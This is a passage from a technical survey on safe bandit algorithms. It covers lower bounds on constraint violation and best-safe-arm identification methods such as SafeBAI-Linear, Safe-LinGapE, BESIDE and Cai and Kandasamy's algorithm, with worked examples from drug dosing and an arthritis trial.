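Unlike Gangrade and colleagues, Aggarwal measures violation as the largest total overspend over any stretch of consecutive rounds, where underspending can offset overspending. The result still applies to $V_T$, because $V_T$ is never smaller than this measure. The two are equal in the second problem, where no action costs less than the limit.

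These lower bounds are consistent with the guarantees for DOSS and OLP. Gangrade and colleagues and Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove a minimum of order $\sqrt T$ but leave open whether the logarithmic factors in the upper bounds are necessary. Aggarwal shows that a method with worst-case regret of order $\sqrt T$ must have some logarithmic factor in its violation. His algorithm, LEDGER, matches this lower bound, with regret of order $\sqrt T$ and overspend of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$.

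LC-LUCB has no violation and regret of order $\sqrt T$. This doesn't contradict Aggarwal's bound, because LC-LUCB starts from an action that is a fixed amount below the threshold, while no action in Aggarwal's second problem has any such margin. OPLP's small violation similarly depends on some choice that exceeds every provider's minimum by a fixed amount.

The limit is also fixed in all these problems. If it can change from round to round, random changes can look exactly like measurement noise. Aggarwal proves that with a changing limit and an unknown noise distribution, either regret or $V_T$ must be at least $\min(\sigma,1)\,T/6$ on some problem.

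### Evidence from unsafe trials

In the arthritis example, a doubly optimistic learner gives the 300 mg dose to several hundred patients and learns that its infection rate is above the limit. A cautious learner that treats the doses as unrelated never tries it, so it cannot tell whether the dose is dangerous or is safe but not yet certified. With a linear model, the cautious learner can use data on smaller doses to estimate the harm of larger ones, but it still has no direct evidence about doses that exceed the limit.

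This evidence can help identify the best safe arm, because over a long enough run the learner plays every bad arm rarely, and its most-played arm is very likely the right one. But doubly optimistic play has no stopping rule, and its probability of error falls slowly. If the limit is so high that every arm is safe, the method is essentially kl-UCB, whose probability of error can shrink only as a power of $T$.

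An eligible arm is also not necessarily safe. After 25,000 patients on 150 mg, the estimated infection rate would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point, but the true rate is only 0.1 points below the limit. The learner could keep using that dose without ever establishing that it is safe. Before recommending a dose, it would also have to check that the upper confidence bound on the infection rate is below the limit. The 75 mg dose would pass this check easily with the same amount of data.

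The learner also may not find out which of the rejected arms are safe. It abandons the 25 mg dose after about 317 patients, when the infection rate is only about two standard errors above the limit. That is enough to choose a better dose, but it would be weak evidence for a doctor who later wanted to know whether 25 mg was safe.

With a continuous range of actions, the learner can identify which limits bind at the best action long before it knows exactly where that action lies. A company might learn, for example, that customer annoyance is what limits its advertising, without knowing exactly how much advertising customers will accept. *Doubly-Optimistic Play* proposes identifying the binding limits as a goal in its own right and leaves open how many trials it would take. Exact answers are harder to obtain. Das, Azize and Basu show in *Safely Optimal* that identifying the best safe mix of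 arms exactly is statistically unstable when the constraints are unknown.

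## Finding the best arm while trying only safe actions

A doctor may want to know which of several drugs is best but be allowed to give only safe doses. The low-regret methods above cannot identify the best drug, because they have no rule for when to end the trial.

To rule out a drug, the learner has to show that even the drug's largest safe dose does less good than some other drug. The learner does not know that dose in advance and is not allowed to give it for much of the trial. Results at low doses can be misleading. For example, drugs A and C look equally good at dose 0.1.

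### SafeBAI-Linear

Wang and colleagues designed SafeBAI-Linear for trials in which benefit and harm are both proportional to dose. It runs in epochs, with a tolerance $\epsilon$ that starts at 1/2 and halves with each new epoch. The trial starts with $d$ drugs, and in epoch $\ell$ the learner does the following.

1. It gives each surviving drug $i$ at its largest certified dose $x_i$ to $2\sigma^2\log(8d\ell^2/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ patients, rounded up. This is enough to measure the mean benefit and mean harm at that dose to within $\epsilon$.
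2. It divides both averages by the dose. The resulting estimates $\hat\theta_i$ and $\hat\mu_i$, of benefit and harm per unit, each have a margin of error $m_i = \epsilon/x_i$.
3. It updates two doses for each drug:

$$x_i^{\text{safe}} = \frac{\tau}{\hat\mu_i + m_i}, \qquad x_i^{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{\tau}{\hat\mu_i - m_i} .$$

4. It bounds the drug's best safe benefit, which must lie between $x_i^{\text{safe}}(\hat\theta_i - m_i)$ and $x_i^{\text{unsafe}}(\hat\theta_i + m_i)$.
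5. It drops every drug whose upper bound is below another drug's lower bound. If one drug remains, it stops and recommends that drug.

The learner never gives the certified unsafe dose. It can calculate that dose from results at smaller doses because the model is a straight line. If $m_i$ is larger than $\hat\mu_i$, the data do not yet rule out any dose, and the learner uses the largest dose available.

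With probability at least $1-\delta$, every interval in every epoch contains its true value. In that case, every dose given is safe and the best drug is never dropped, so both guarantees hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$.

### Two batches of 400 patients

Suppose the noise has scale 1, each batch has 400 patients per drug, and the learner uses a two-sigma interval. The average of 400 results has a standard error of 0.05, so the margin is 0.1. Dividing by the dose of 0.1 gives a margin of 1 on harm per unit of dose. If the measured averages equal the true means, drug A might do as much as 2 units of harm per unit of dose, so its certified dose is 0.5. Another 400 patients at dose 0.5 reduce the margin to 0.2, and the certified dose rises to $1/1.2$, or 0.83.

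| Batch | Drug | Dose given | Certified safe dose | Certified unsafe dose | Best safe benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.1 | 0.50 | none yet | at least 0 |
| 1 | B | 0.1 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0 to 3.80 |
| 1 | C | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.50 |
| 2 | A | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.67 to 1.50 |
| 2 | B | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.37 to 0.92 |
| 2 | C | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.07 to 0.36 |

After the second batch, the learner can drop drug C because C's best safe benefit is at most 0.36, while A's is at least 0.67. It can do this without finding C's largest safe dose exactly. Drug B stays because its best safe benefit might still be 0.92.

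With a third batch of 400, A's best safe benefit would be at least 0.79 and B's at most 0.81, which is not quite enough to choose A. More batches of the same size would not help if the learner used only the latest one, as SafeBAI-Linear does. Drug A's certified dose would level off at 0.9, and the two bounds would approach 0.8 from opposite sides without crossing. The algorithm therefore halves the tolerance, which takes about four times as many patients. With a third batch of 1,600, A's best safe benefit is at least 0.89 and B's at most 0.70, so the trial ends. Discarding the old batches wastes little data, since together they are only about a third as large as the latest one.

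SafeBAI-Linear's own intervals are wider than two sigma because they must all hold simultaneously. At $\delta = 0.05$, its first four epochs use 50, 242, 1,072 and 4,581 patients per drug. If every average again equals its true mean, the learner drops C after the third epoch and B after the fourth, for a total of about 13,300 trials. More than two thirds of these trials are in the fourth epoch, which separates A from B.

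### The fewest trials that could be enough

Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound, and they prove it for a learner with an advantage. This learner may give any safe dose from the first round, without having to certify it. Write $\Delta_i$ for the difference between the best safe benefits of the best drug $i^*$ and drug $i$. With normal noise of scale 1 and no maximum dose, the number of trials satisfies

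$$\mathbb{E}[N] \ge \frac23 \log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta} \sum_{i\ne i^*} \frac{1 + (\theta_{i^*}/\mu_{i^*})^2 + (\theta_i/\mu_i)^2}{\Delta_i^2} .$$

The 1 in the numerator gives the usual sum of inverse squared gaps from best-arm identification. The other two terms account for the samples needed to locate the safety limit.

| Drug | $\Delta_i$ | Usual term | Cost of locating the limit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
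| B | 0.4 | 6.25 | 8.50 | 14.75 |
| C | 0.8 | 1.56 | 1.63 | 3.19 |
| Total | | 7.8 | 10.1 | 17.9 |

At $\delta = 0.05$ the factor in front of the sum is 1.41, so any method needs at least about 25 trials.

The extra terms arise because a drug can be better than it seems in two ways. Drug B would match A if its benefit per unit were 1.5 instead of 0.9. It would also match A if its harm per unit were 0.9 instead of 1.5, because doctors could then safely give more of it. The learner has to rule out both possibilities before it can drop B.

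The figure of 25 trials is a weak bound because the proof changes only one of the two numbers at a time and averages the results. If drug B had a benefit and a harm of 1.2 per unit, it would also match A, and this account is closer to the real drug B than either of the others. Applying the same proof method to this account, and to a similar one for drug C, raises the minimum to about 66 trials.

### The price of a low starting dose

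The upper bound for SafeBAI-Linear contains the same sum as the lower bound, plus a term for the climb from the starting dose. If no drug's maximum dose is safe and the starting dose is $x_0$, the number of trials is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

$$\log\frac d\delta \sum_{i\ne i^*}\left[ \frac{1 + (\theta_{i^*}/\mu_{i^*})^2 + (\theta_i/\mu_i)^2}{\Delta_i^2} + \max\Big\{\frac{1}{\tau^8},\; C_\tau\,\xi\Big(\frac{1}{x_0\mu_i}\Big),\; C_\tau\,\xi\Big(\frac{1}{x_0\mu_{i^*}}\Big)\Big\}\right],$$

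where $C_\tau$ depends only on the threshold and $\xi(z) = 2^{4\sqrt{\log_2 z}}$ for $z\ge 2$. The function $\xi$ grows more slowly than any power of $z$. For drug A, lowering the starting dose from 0.1 to 0.001 raises $\xi$ from about 160 to about 6,300, a factor of 40. A learner that stayed at the starting dose would need 10,000 times as many trials for the same information.

The climb takes so few samples because it accelerates. While a dose is far below the limit, the margin $m_i$ is much larger than the harm per unit, and the next certified dose is about $\tau/\epsilon$ times the current one. With a threshold of 1, the dose therefore grows by successive factors of roughly 2, 4, 8 and so on. The next table applies the algorithm's rules to the three drugs, again with $\delta = 0.05$, unit noise and averages equal to the true means.

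| Starting dose | Trials until only drug A remains |
|---|---|
| Each drug's largest safe dose | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 13,300 |
| 0.01 | 56,300 |
| 0.001 | 75,500 |

The totals rise unevenly because the learner can drop a drug only at the end of an epoch, and each epoch is more than four times as long as the one before. Even the total in the first row is far above the lower bound. The two bounds match only up to constants and logarithms, and SafeBAI-Linear's constants are large.

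If two drugs are nearly equal, $1/\Delta_i^2$ is so large that climbing safely to higher doses adds almost nothing to the order of the sample complexity. Requiring greater confidence does not make the climb less important, since $\log(d/\delta)$ multiplies both terms of the sample complexity. Safety affects regret differently, because in LC-LUCB's bound a factor that depends on the starting action multiplies the regret for the whole run.

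The $1/\tau^8$ term equals $10^8$ for a threshold of 0.1, but it is probably loose. The learner never goes below its starting dose, and the dose starts to rise as soon as the tolerance is smaller than the margin below the threshold.

For some drugs, the maximum dose is safe, for example because of the size of a tablet. The bound then has an extra term that grows with the inverse square of that dose's safety gap, because the learner may have to certify the dose. The proof shows that the learner can sometimes finish without certifying it, but the stated bound does not reflect this.

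### When harm and benefit follow unknown curves

Real dose responses are rarely straight lines. In their second model, Wang and colleagues assume only that harm rises with dose, that benefit never falls as dose rises, and that neither rises by more than one unit per unit of dose. The learner can still certify safe doses. For example, if a dose of 2 does 0.95 units of harm and the limit is 1, a dose of 2.05 must be safe.

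But safe trials alone can no longer rule out a drug. After a dose of 2, the harm curve might flatten and reach the limit only at a dose of 10, where the benefit could be much greater. Testing 2.05 and then slightly larger doses does not rule this out, because the curve might flatten just beyond the last dose tested. The learner needs a dose whose harm it knows to be above the limit. Since benefit never falls as the dose rises, the benefit at that dose is at least as high as at any safe dose.

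Wang and colleagues therefore let the learner give doses with a mean harm of up to $\tau + \epsilon_{\text{safe}}$, where the experimenter chooses $\epsilon_{\text{safe}}$. Their algorithm, SafeBAI-Monotonic, keeps two doses for each drug.

1. It raises the safe dose by $\tau - \text{measured harm} - \epsilon$, which cannot take the harm past the limit. It repeats this until the measured harm is within $2\epsilon$ of the limit.
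2. It raises the second dose in the same way, but with $\tau+\epsilon_{\text{safe}}$ as the limit. It stops when the lower confidence bound on that dose's harm reaches $\tau$, which proves that the dose has crossed the true limit.
3. In later epochs it moves the second dose back towards the limit by repeated halving, and keeps it only where the harm is still certain to be at least $\tau$.
4. It drops a drug if the benefit measured at the drug's second dose is at least $2\epsilon$ below the benefit of another drug at its safe dose. It then halves $\epsilon$ and continues with the remaining drugs.

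The allowance has a large effect on the length of the trial. To be sure of crossing the limit without exceeding the allowance, the learner may have to measure harm to within an eighth of $\epsilon_{\text{safe}}$. If harm rises by at least $1/L$ per unit of dose near the limit, and drug $i$'s largest safe dose is $\bar x_i$, the main part of the upper bound is

$$\log\frac1\delta\sum_{i\ne i^*}\frac{1+L^3+(1+L)\,(\bar x_i/\epsilon_{\text{safe}})^2}{\Delta_i^2} .$$

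With $L=1$ and a largest safe dose of 1, the numerator is 202 when the allowance is 0.1 and 802 when it is 0.05. The learner does not need to know $L$.

The learner also raises the dose more slowly than in the straight-line model, because a single measurement no longer determines the slope of the whole curve. It has to add to the dose rather than multiply it, so the bound contains a term proportional to the distance between the starting dose and the limit.

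SafeBAI-Monotonic does not guarantee that every round stays within the threshold $\tau$. An experimenter who cannot accept any excess could run it with a lower threshold. If the real limit is 1, a threshold of 0.95 with an allowance of 0.05 above it keeps every dose within the limit. The learner then finds the drug that is best at a harm of 0.95, but a different drug might be slightly better at 1.

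A stronger assumption about the curves can remove the need to cross the limit. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) assumes that harm is smooth enough to predict at slightly larger, untested doses from results at one dose. In a simulated trial where a drug's toxicity increased with both dose and age, the paper's algorithm, M-SafeUCB, located the safe boundary very closely and never sampled an unsafe point.

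### Safe-LinGapE

In a general linear bandit, unlike in the dosing trial, the arms share information, and the most useful arm to sample may not be a leading candidate. Shang and colleagues study identification in this setting. Their example is a telecommunications company that wants to find the best way to divide power among its base stations. Cost hardly matters during the test phase, but customers must still get a minimum quality of service. The learner can play each arm at any level between 0 and 1, and the level multiplies both reward and cost.

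Their algorithm, Safe-LinGapE, has two phases. The first is forced exploration, in which the learner plays randomly at a known safe level, as in Safe-LUCB. The learner then certifies a safe level for each arm, using the same calculation as for the drug doses. In the second phase, it treats these scaled arms as an ordinary identification problem and applies an existing method, LinGapE. Each round has three steps.

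1. The learner finds the arm that looks best, and the rival that might exceed it by the most.
2. If the rival's largest possible lead is at most a tolerance $\epsilon$, it stops and recommends the arm that looks best.
3. Otherwise it plays whichever arm most reduces the uncertainty about the difference between the two.

The learner always plays an arm at its full certified level, because a higher level gives more information.

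The second phase can compare only the certified levels. Let $g$ be the certified level of the best arm and $g^*$ its largest safe level. With the required confidence, the recommended action then satisfies

$$r(a^*) - r(\hat a) \le \Big(1-\frac{g}{g^*}\Big)\,r(a^*) + \epsilon .$$

If forced exploration certifies only 80% of the largest safe level, the learner may lose a fifth of the reward no matter how long the second phase lasts. It may also choose the wrong arm. Suppose drug D has a benefit of 2 and a harm of 2.5 per unit, so its best safe benefit is 0.8, compared with 1 for drug A. With a margin of 1 on harm per unit, the certified doses are 0.5 for A and 0.29 for D. A learner comparing benefits at these doses would recommend D, which gives 0.57, over A, which gives 0.5. SafeBAI-Linear avoids this mistake by also calculating how much benefit each drug might give at doses it has not yet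 certified.

The first phase must therefore last long enough for the certified level to come close to the true one. If $c$ is the best arm's mean cost at full level and $w$ is the margin on that cost, the share of reward lost is at most $2w/(c+2w)$. To keep this loss below $\epsilon/2$, the margin must be about $\epsilon c/(4r(a^*))$ or less. Since the margin shrinks as the square root of the number of rounds, the length of forced exploration is of order

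$$\frac{\beta^2}{\lambda_{\min}} \left(\frac{r(a^*)}{c\,\epsilon}\right)^2$$

for arms of length 1. Here $\beta$ is the radius of the confidence set and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the information that an average round provides about the least explored direction. That information is proportional to the square of the starting level, so a starting level of 0.2 requires 25 times as many rounds as full level would.

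Shang and colleagues call this extra term in the sample complexity the price of safety. It grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ even if the best arm is much better than the others. SafeBAI-Linear has no such term because it only has to identify the right drug, while Safe-LinGapE also guarantees that the recommended level is nearly the best safe one. The experimenter also cannot calculate the required length in advance, because the formula depends on the reward and cost of the best arm. Shang and colleagues suggest updating the certified levels throughout the trial, but their analysis does not cover this.

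The experiment tested Safe-LinGapE on a hard problem with four arms in three dimensions. Two arms were nearly identical, with mean rewards of 2 and 1.99. A third arm had no reward but gave the most information about the difference between those two. The safety limit capped play of this third arm at half its full level. The results below compare the two methods after 800 rounds of forced exploration at level 0.2, averaged over ten runs.

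| Method | Stopping time | Unsafe pulls |
|---|---|---|
| LinGapE, which ignores the limit | 1,915 | 93.5% |
| Safe-LinGapE | 4,254 | 0% |

The safety limit slowed the trial even though it did not restrict the best arm, because a pull at half level provides only a quarter of the information. A low-regret learner would have had little reason to play the third arm, so the limit would have affected it much less.

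Shang and colleagues had no lower bound for safe identification in linear bandits to compare these figures with. Das and colleagues have since derived two lower bounds for identifying a safe mix of arms when the linear constraints are unknown.

### SafeBAI against Safe-LTS and SafeOpt

Wang and colleagues compared their algorithms with Safe-LTS, the Thompson sampling method for low regret, and with SafeOpt, which searches for the highest safe value of an unknown smooth function. Neither method has a rule for stopping once it has found the best arm, so Wang and colleagues added one to each. Safe-LTS used nearly the same stopping test as SafeBAI-Linear, but with its own confidence intervals. SafeOpt, which worked with 50 possible doses per drug, stopped once it had found all the safe doses that might be optimal and one drug's lower confidence bound exceeded the upper bounds of all the others.

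The first experiment used the straight-line model with 5, 10 and 20 drugs. The first two were drugs A and B, and the rest were copies of drug C. The starting dose was 0.1, the noise variance was 0.5, and each result was an average over 10 runs. All three methods found the best drug in every run without giving an unsafe dose, and SafeBAI-Linear needed far fewer trials than the other two.

This comparison partly measures the stopping rules. SafeOpt's first condition requires more than identifying the best drug, because a learner can know that drug A is best without having found A's best dose. With 10 drugs, Wang and colleagues also tracked the simple regret of recommending the drug that looked best so far, at its largest certified dose. This measure is fairer to the rivals because it does not depend on when a method stops, and it also fell fastest under SafeBAI-Linear.

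Wang and colleagues suggest that both rivals wasted trials on finding the largest safe doses of inferior drugs. A simulated trial of two drugs given together, in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (2024), supports this explanation for methods like SafeOpt. One such method kept exploring poor combinations near the safe boundary, while the paper's own algorithm, M-SafeOpt, eliminated them and soon concentrated on the promising ones. The explanation fits Safe-LTS less well, because a low-regret method avoids inferior drugs. Safe-LTS more likely took longer because it was slow to gather enough evidence to rule those drugs out.

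The second experiment compared SafeBAI-Monotonic with SafeOpt on 3, 5, 10 and 20 drugs with curved responses, averaging over 20 runs. SafeBAI-Monotonic needed roughly half as many trials as SafeOpt in every case. Both methods used simplified confidence widths instead of those in their theory. Wang and colleagues report that neither method gave an unsafe dose, but for SafeBAI-Monotonic "unsafe" must mean above the limit plus the allowance, since it cannot drop a drug without crossing the limit.

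The curves in this experiment make little sense as a model of drugs. At dose $x$, the benefit and harm of drug $i$ are

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta_i x}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu_i x}},$$

with $\mu_i = 1$ for every drug. Both equal 0.5 at a dose of zero. The limit on harm is 0.3, so a patient who takes nothing is already over it, and the largest safe dose is about −0.85. The doses in the experiment ran from −3 to −0.5.

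The test is still valid for rising curves in general, because adding 3 to every dose makes the doses positive and leaves the problem otherwise unchanged. But it is an easy test, because at every safe dose the best drug has a benefit of about 0.5 and the others have almost none. The learner can see at the starting dose which drug is ahead, and then only has to check that no other drug catches up before the limit. The results therefore do not show how the two methods compare when the drugs are close.

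## Finding the best safe arm when unsafe arms may be tested

In laboratory screening, chemists can measure a compound's toxicity as often as they like, because the safety limit applies only to the compound they finally recommend.

The learner needs no safe starting action in this case, because the safety requirement applies only to the arm it finally recommends. It can begin by testing every arm once, even the most dangerous. The arms can also be unrelated, since the learner can measure each arm's safety directly instead of predicting it from safer arms. The remaining difficulty is deciding how to divide trials between learning about rewards and learning about safety.

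### Two grounds for rejecting an arm

The learner can reject an arm by showing either that it is unsafe or that a safe arm has a higher reward. If the arm has a higher reward than the best safe arm, the learner has to show that it is unsafe. If the arm is unsafe and also has a lower reward than the best safe arm, one of these facts may take far fewer samples to show than the other.

Camilleri and colleagues illustrate this with three unrelated arms. The table adds hypothetical numbers to their example. The last two columns show the inverse square of each gap, which is proportional to the number of trials needed.

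| Arm | Reward | Cost | Settling its reward | Settling its safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | highest | 0.3 below the limit | – | 11 |
| 2 | 0.01 less than arm 1 | 0.4 above the limit | 10,000 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.4 less than arm 1 | 0.01 above the limit | 6 | 10,000 |

The plan with the smallest total, about 24, is to show that arm 1 is safe, arm 2 is unsafe and arm 3 is inferior. The order matters for arm 3 because another arm's higher reward shows that arm 3 is inferior only if that other arm is safe.

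A simpler plan would find all the safe arms first and then look for the best of them. Katz-Samuels and Scott (2018) study the first stage as a separate problem in *Feasible Arm Identification*, where the learner has a fixed number of trials to find which arms have means inside a given polyhedron. They prove a lower bound that two of their three algorithms match up to constants. The full list is useful to an experimenter who wants safe alternatives in reserve, but finding it as a first stage is wasteful because it uses 10,000 units on arm 3, which would lose on reward anyway. In a follow-up, *Top Feasible Arm Identification*, Katz-Samuels and Scott (2019) look directly for the best few arms that satisfy the constraint, and their algorithms beat the two-stage plan in theory and in experiments.

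### BESIDE

Camilleri and colleagues' algorithm, BESIDE, applies the same idea to linear bandits. It distinguishes the actions the learner can test from the arms it can recommend. For example, a company that wants an accurate classifier might pay people to label individual examples. Labeling an example is then a test, and the possible classifiers are the arms.

BESIDE works in rounds, with a tolerance that halves each time. Every trial returns a reward and a cost. Each round has three phases.

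1. The learner calculates what share of the next batch each test action should receive in order to measure every arm's cost accurately enough. An arm needs less accuracy if it already appears to be far from the limit or far behind in reward.
2. It runs the batch and estimates every arm's safety gap.
3. It calculates a second set of shares, this time to measure the difference in reward between each arm and an arm that it has certified as safe. It runs this batch and updates the value gaps.

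After the last round, the learner compares the arms that pass its safety check once more and recommends the best.

The bound on the number of trials has one term for safety and one for reward. Suppose there is one safety limit and the current tolerance is $e$. Write $g(x)$ for the size of arm $x$'s safety gap, $u(x)$ for its excess over the limit (zero if it is safe), and $v_e(x)$ for its shortfall in reward against the best arm that is at least $e$ inside the limit (zero if it has no shortfall). If $A(\lambda)$ is the information from an average trial under the shares $\lambda$, the two terms are of order

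$$\min_\lambda \max_x \frac{\|x\|^2_{A(\lambda)^{-1}}}{\big(g(x)+u(x)+v_e(x)+e\big)^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \min_\lambda \max_x \frac{\|x-a^*\|^2_{A(\lambda)^{-1}}}{\big(u(x)+v_e(x)+e\big)^2},$$

multiplied by $\log(1/\delta)$ and other logarithmic factors. Each term takes its largest value over all tolerances from the final one, $\epsilon$, upwards.

The first numerator is the uncertainty about an arm's own cost. Few samples are needed to settle the arm if its cost is far from the limit on either side, or if a clearly safe arm has much more reward. The second numerator is the uncertainty about the difference between the arm and the best safe arm. This comparison needs few samples if the arm is very unsafe or has much less reward. In the three-arm example, both denominators are large for arm 2 because of its large excess, and for arm 3 because of its large shortfall. BESIDE therefore never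 uses samples to resolve the gaps of 0.01.

With a smaller tolerance $e$, more arms count as safely inside the limit, so the learner has better arms to compare the others with, but certifying those arms takes more trials. The learner therefore lowers the tolerance gradually.

### Why BESIDE plans each batch twice

Camilleri and colleagues prove that neither kind of batch is enough alone. One of their examples has two candidate arms and two test actions, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. With one choice of numbers, the candidates are $(0.25, 0.5)$ and $(0.75, 0.51)$. The first coordinate is the reward and the second is the cost, and the cost limit is 0.505. The learner knows the candidates' coordinates but not how reward and cost depend on them.

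The second candidate has more reward, so the learner has to show that it is unsafe. The candidates differ by $(0.5, 0.01)$, so the best plan for comparing their rewards puts only about 2% of trials on the second coordinate. But the cost depends entirely on that coordinate, and the best plan for measuring the second candidate's cost puts about 40% of trials there.

In problems of this type, a learner that uses only the reward plan needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^3$ trials, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for BESIDE. In a second example, a learner that uses only the safety plan needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^{3/2}$ trials, compared with $1/\epsilon$ for BESIDE.

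In the worst case, BESIDE needs no more trials than finding the best arm with no safety limit, up to logarithmic factors. The extra trials that Shang and colleagues' method needs for safety therefore come from restricting which arms can be tested, not from requiring the final choice to be safe.

BESIDE's recommended arm may exceed the limit by the tolerance $\epsilon$. As with SafeBAI-Monotonic, an experimenter who cannot accept this could lower the limit, but BESIDE would then guarantee a reward close only to the best among arms within the lowered limit.

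In simulations, Camilleri and colleagues compared BESIDE with the two-stage plan on unrelated arms that were all safe. The best arm was hard to certify as safe, but the second-best was easy. BESIDE used fewer trials, about half as many with 100 arms.

BESIDE's calculations are impractical for very large sets of arms, so the experiments with classifiers used a simpler method that samples from an even mixture of the two plans. One task was to predict which of the 48,842 people in a data set earn more than \$50,000 a year, with a limit on the false discovery rate, the share of predicted high earners who earn less. The method needed about half as many labels as random sampling to reach a given false discovery rate. The reduction was similar on a smaller set of credit records.

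### Separate tests for reward and risk

BESIDE assumes that each trial measures reward and cost together. In drug discovery, these tests are usually separate, and a chemist who knows a compound is toxic has no reason to measure its potency. Cai and Kandasamy therefore let the learner choose both an arm and a test in each round. The arms are unrelated, and each has one reward and $N$ risks. An arm is safe if the mean of every risk is below 1/2.

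For arm $i$ with mean reward $r_i$ and mean risks $c_{i,1},\dots,c_{i,N}$, the difficulty of settling its safety is

$$h_i^{\text{safe}} = \begin{cases} \big(\max_\ell c_{i,\ell} - \tfrac12\big)^{-2} & \text{if the arm is unsafe,} \\[4pt] \sum_{\ell} \big(c_{i,\ell}-\tfrac12\big)^{-2} & \text{if the arm is safe.} \end{cases}$$

The learner has to check every risk to show that an arm is safe, but one excessive risk is enough to show that it is unsafe, so only the largest risk matters in that case. The difficulty of evaluating arm $i$'s reward is $h_i^{\text{value}} = (r(a^*) - r_i)^{-2}$. The complexity $H$ of the whole problem is the sum of one contribution from each arm.

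| Kind of arm | Contribution to $H$ |
|---|---|
| Best safe arm | $h^{\text{safe}}$, plus the inverse square of its lead over the next-best safe arm, if there is one |
| Safe, with less reward | $h^{\text{value}}$ |
| Unsafe, with more reward | $h^{\text{safe}}$ |
| Unsafe, with less reward | the smaller of $h^{\text{safe}}$ and $h^{\text{value}}$ |

For normal noise of scale 1, Cai and Kandasamy prove that every method with error probability at most $\delta$ satisfies

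$$\mathbb{E}[N_{\text{tests}}] \ge 2H\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta} .$$

As in the lower bounds above, the proof changes one arm until the right answer changes. Take an arm with one risk that is both unsafe and inferior. To become the answer, it would need both a lower risk and a higher reward. If the learner runs $n_r$ tests of its reward and $n_c$ tests of its risk, the evidence against this possibility is

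$$\frac{n_r}{2h^{\text{value}}} + \frac{n_c}{2h^{\text{safe}}},$$

which must be at least $\log(1/(2.4\,\delta))$. The fewest tests suffice when they are all of the kind with the smaller $h$. For an unsafe arm with more reward than $a^*$, only the second term exists, because that arm would become the answer without any change in its reward.

### Four arms and 137.5 units

A hypothetical problem with one risk and four arms contains each difficulty in turn.

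| Arm | Reward | Risk | $h^{\text{safe}}$ | $h^{\text{value}}$ | Contribution to $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 25 | – | 25 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 100 | – | 100 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 6.25 | 2,500 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.52 | 2,500 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

The total is $H = 137.5$. Determining first which arms are safe takes about 2,631 in the same units, almost all of it for arm 4. Looking for the highest reward first takes even more, because the learner would find arm 2, reject it as unsafe, and then need about 5,000 units to compare the rewards of arms 1 and 3.

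At $\delta = 0.05$, the bound requires at least 583 tests. This excludes tests of arm 1's reward, which the learner needs in order to see that arm 4 is inferior. If the alternative problem lowers arm 1's reward as well as raising arm 4's, the same argument gives a minimum of about 663.

### How the algorithm finds the cheaper ground

The learner does not know in advance which ground for rejecting each arm takes fewer tests to establish, so Cai and Kandasamy's algorithm tests both grounds until one is settled. It runs every test of every arm once, then repeats these steps.

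1. It forms a focus group of the surviving arms that could still have the highest reward, whether or not they are safe.
2. From this group it picks the arm with the highest average reward and, among the rest, the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. It tests the reward of both.
3. For each of the two arms that it has not yet certified as safe, it also tests one risk. It picks the risk that looks most likely to exceed the limit, using an average plus a bonus for risks it has rarely tested.
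4. It drops an arm if the lower confidence bound on any risk is above the limit. It certifies an arm as safe once the upper bounds on all its risks are below the limit.
5. It drops an arm if its upper reward bound is below the lower reward bound of a certified arm.

If the focus group has only one arm, the learner tests only that arm's risks and recommends the arm after certifying that it is safe. If the learner drops every arm, it reports that none is safe.

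In the four-arm problem, arm 2 soon leads on reward and the others leave the focus group. The learner does not eliminate them, because arm 2 may turn out to be unsafe. When the learner finds that arm 2 is unsafe, arms 1 and 3 return to the group, and the learner eliminates arm 3 after a few risk tests. Arm 4 stays outside the group, so the learner tests its risk only a few times and never has to determine whether it is safe.

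As $\delta$ shrinks, the number of tests matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithmic factors. The constants are large, up to 292 in one term. With several risks, finding out which risk of an unsafe arm is the largest takes additional tests. The lower bound does not include these tests, and Cai and Kandasamy leave open how many are necessary.

They compared their algorithm with four others on problems with five arms, three risks and $\delta = 0.1$. TF-LUCB-C comes from the work on top feasible arms, and the last method runs every test on every surviving arm. The table shows the number of tests each method used relative to the number their algorithm used, averaged over ten runs.

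| Problem | Cai and Kandasamy | Safety first | Reward first | TF-LUCB-C | Test everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All other arms have more reward but are unsafe | 1 | 0.58 | 3.09 | 1.77 | 1.81 |
| All arms are safe | 1 | 3.13 | 0.84 | 1.98 | 4.75 |
| A mixture | 1 | 4.00 | 3.47 | 2.78 | 4.06 |

Each two-stage plan does best on the problem that suits it and badly on the other two. Testing safety first does best on the first problem because reward tests cannot eliminate any arms there, and Cai and Kandasamy's algorithm uses roughly half its tests on rewards. The comparison with TF-LUCB-C depends on how its trials are counted. TF-LUCB-C assumes that one trial measures all four numbers, and here each trial counts as four tests. If a single experiment did give all four numbers, TF-LUCB-C would need fewer experiments on all three problems than Cai and Kandasamy's algorithm needs tests.

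### Choosing among five doses

For their drug-discovery example, Cai and Kandasamy used the same arthritis trial as Chen and colleagues and set limits of 50% on adverse events of any kind and 25% on infections. The last column applies the definition of $H$ to these rates.

| Dose | Response | Any adverse event | Infection | Cheaper ground for rejection | Contribution to $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
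| Placebo | 36.0% | 58.0% | 16.0% | inferior | 91 |
| 25 mg | 34.0% | 51.9% | 25.9% | inferior | 64 |
| 75 mg | 46.9% | 61.2% | 18.4% | unsafe | 80 |
| 150 mg | 46.5% | 46.5% | 20.9% | none: best safe dose | 1,411 |
| 300 mg | 53.7% | 61.0% | 29.3% | unsafe | 83 |

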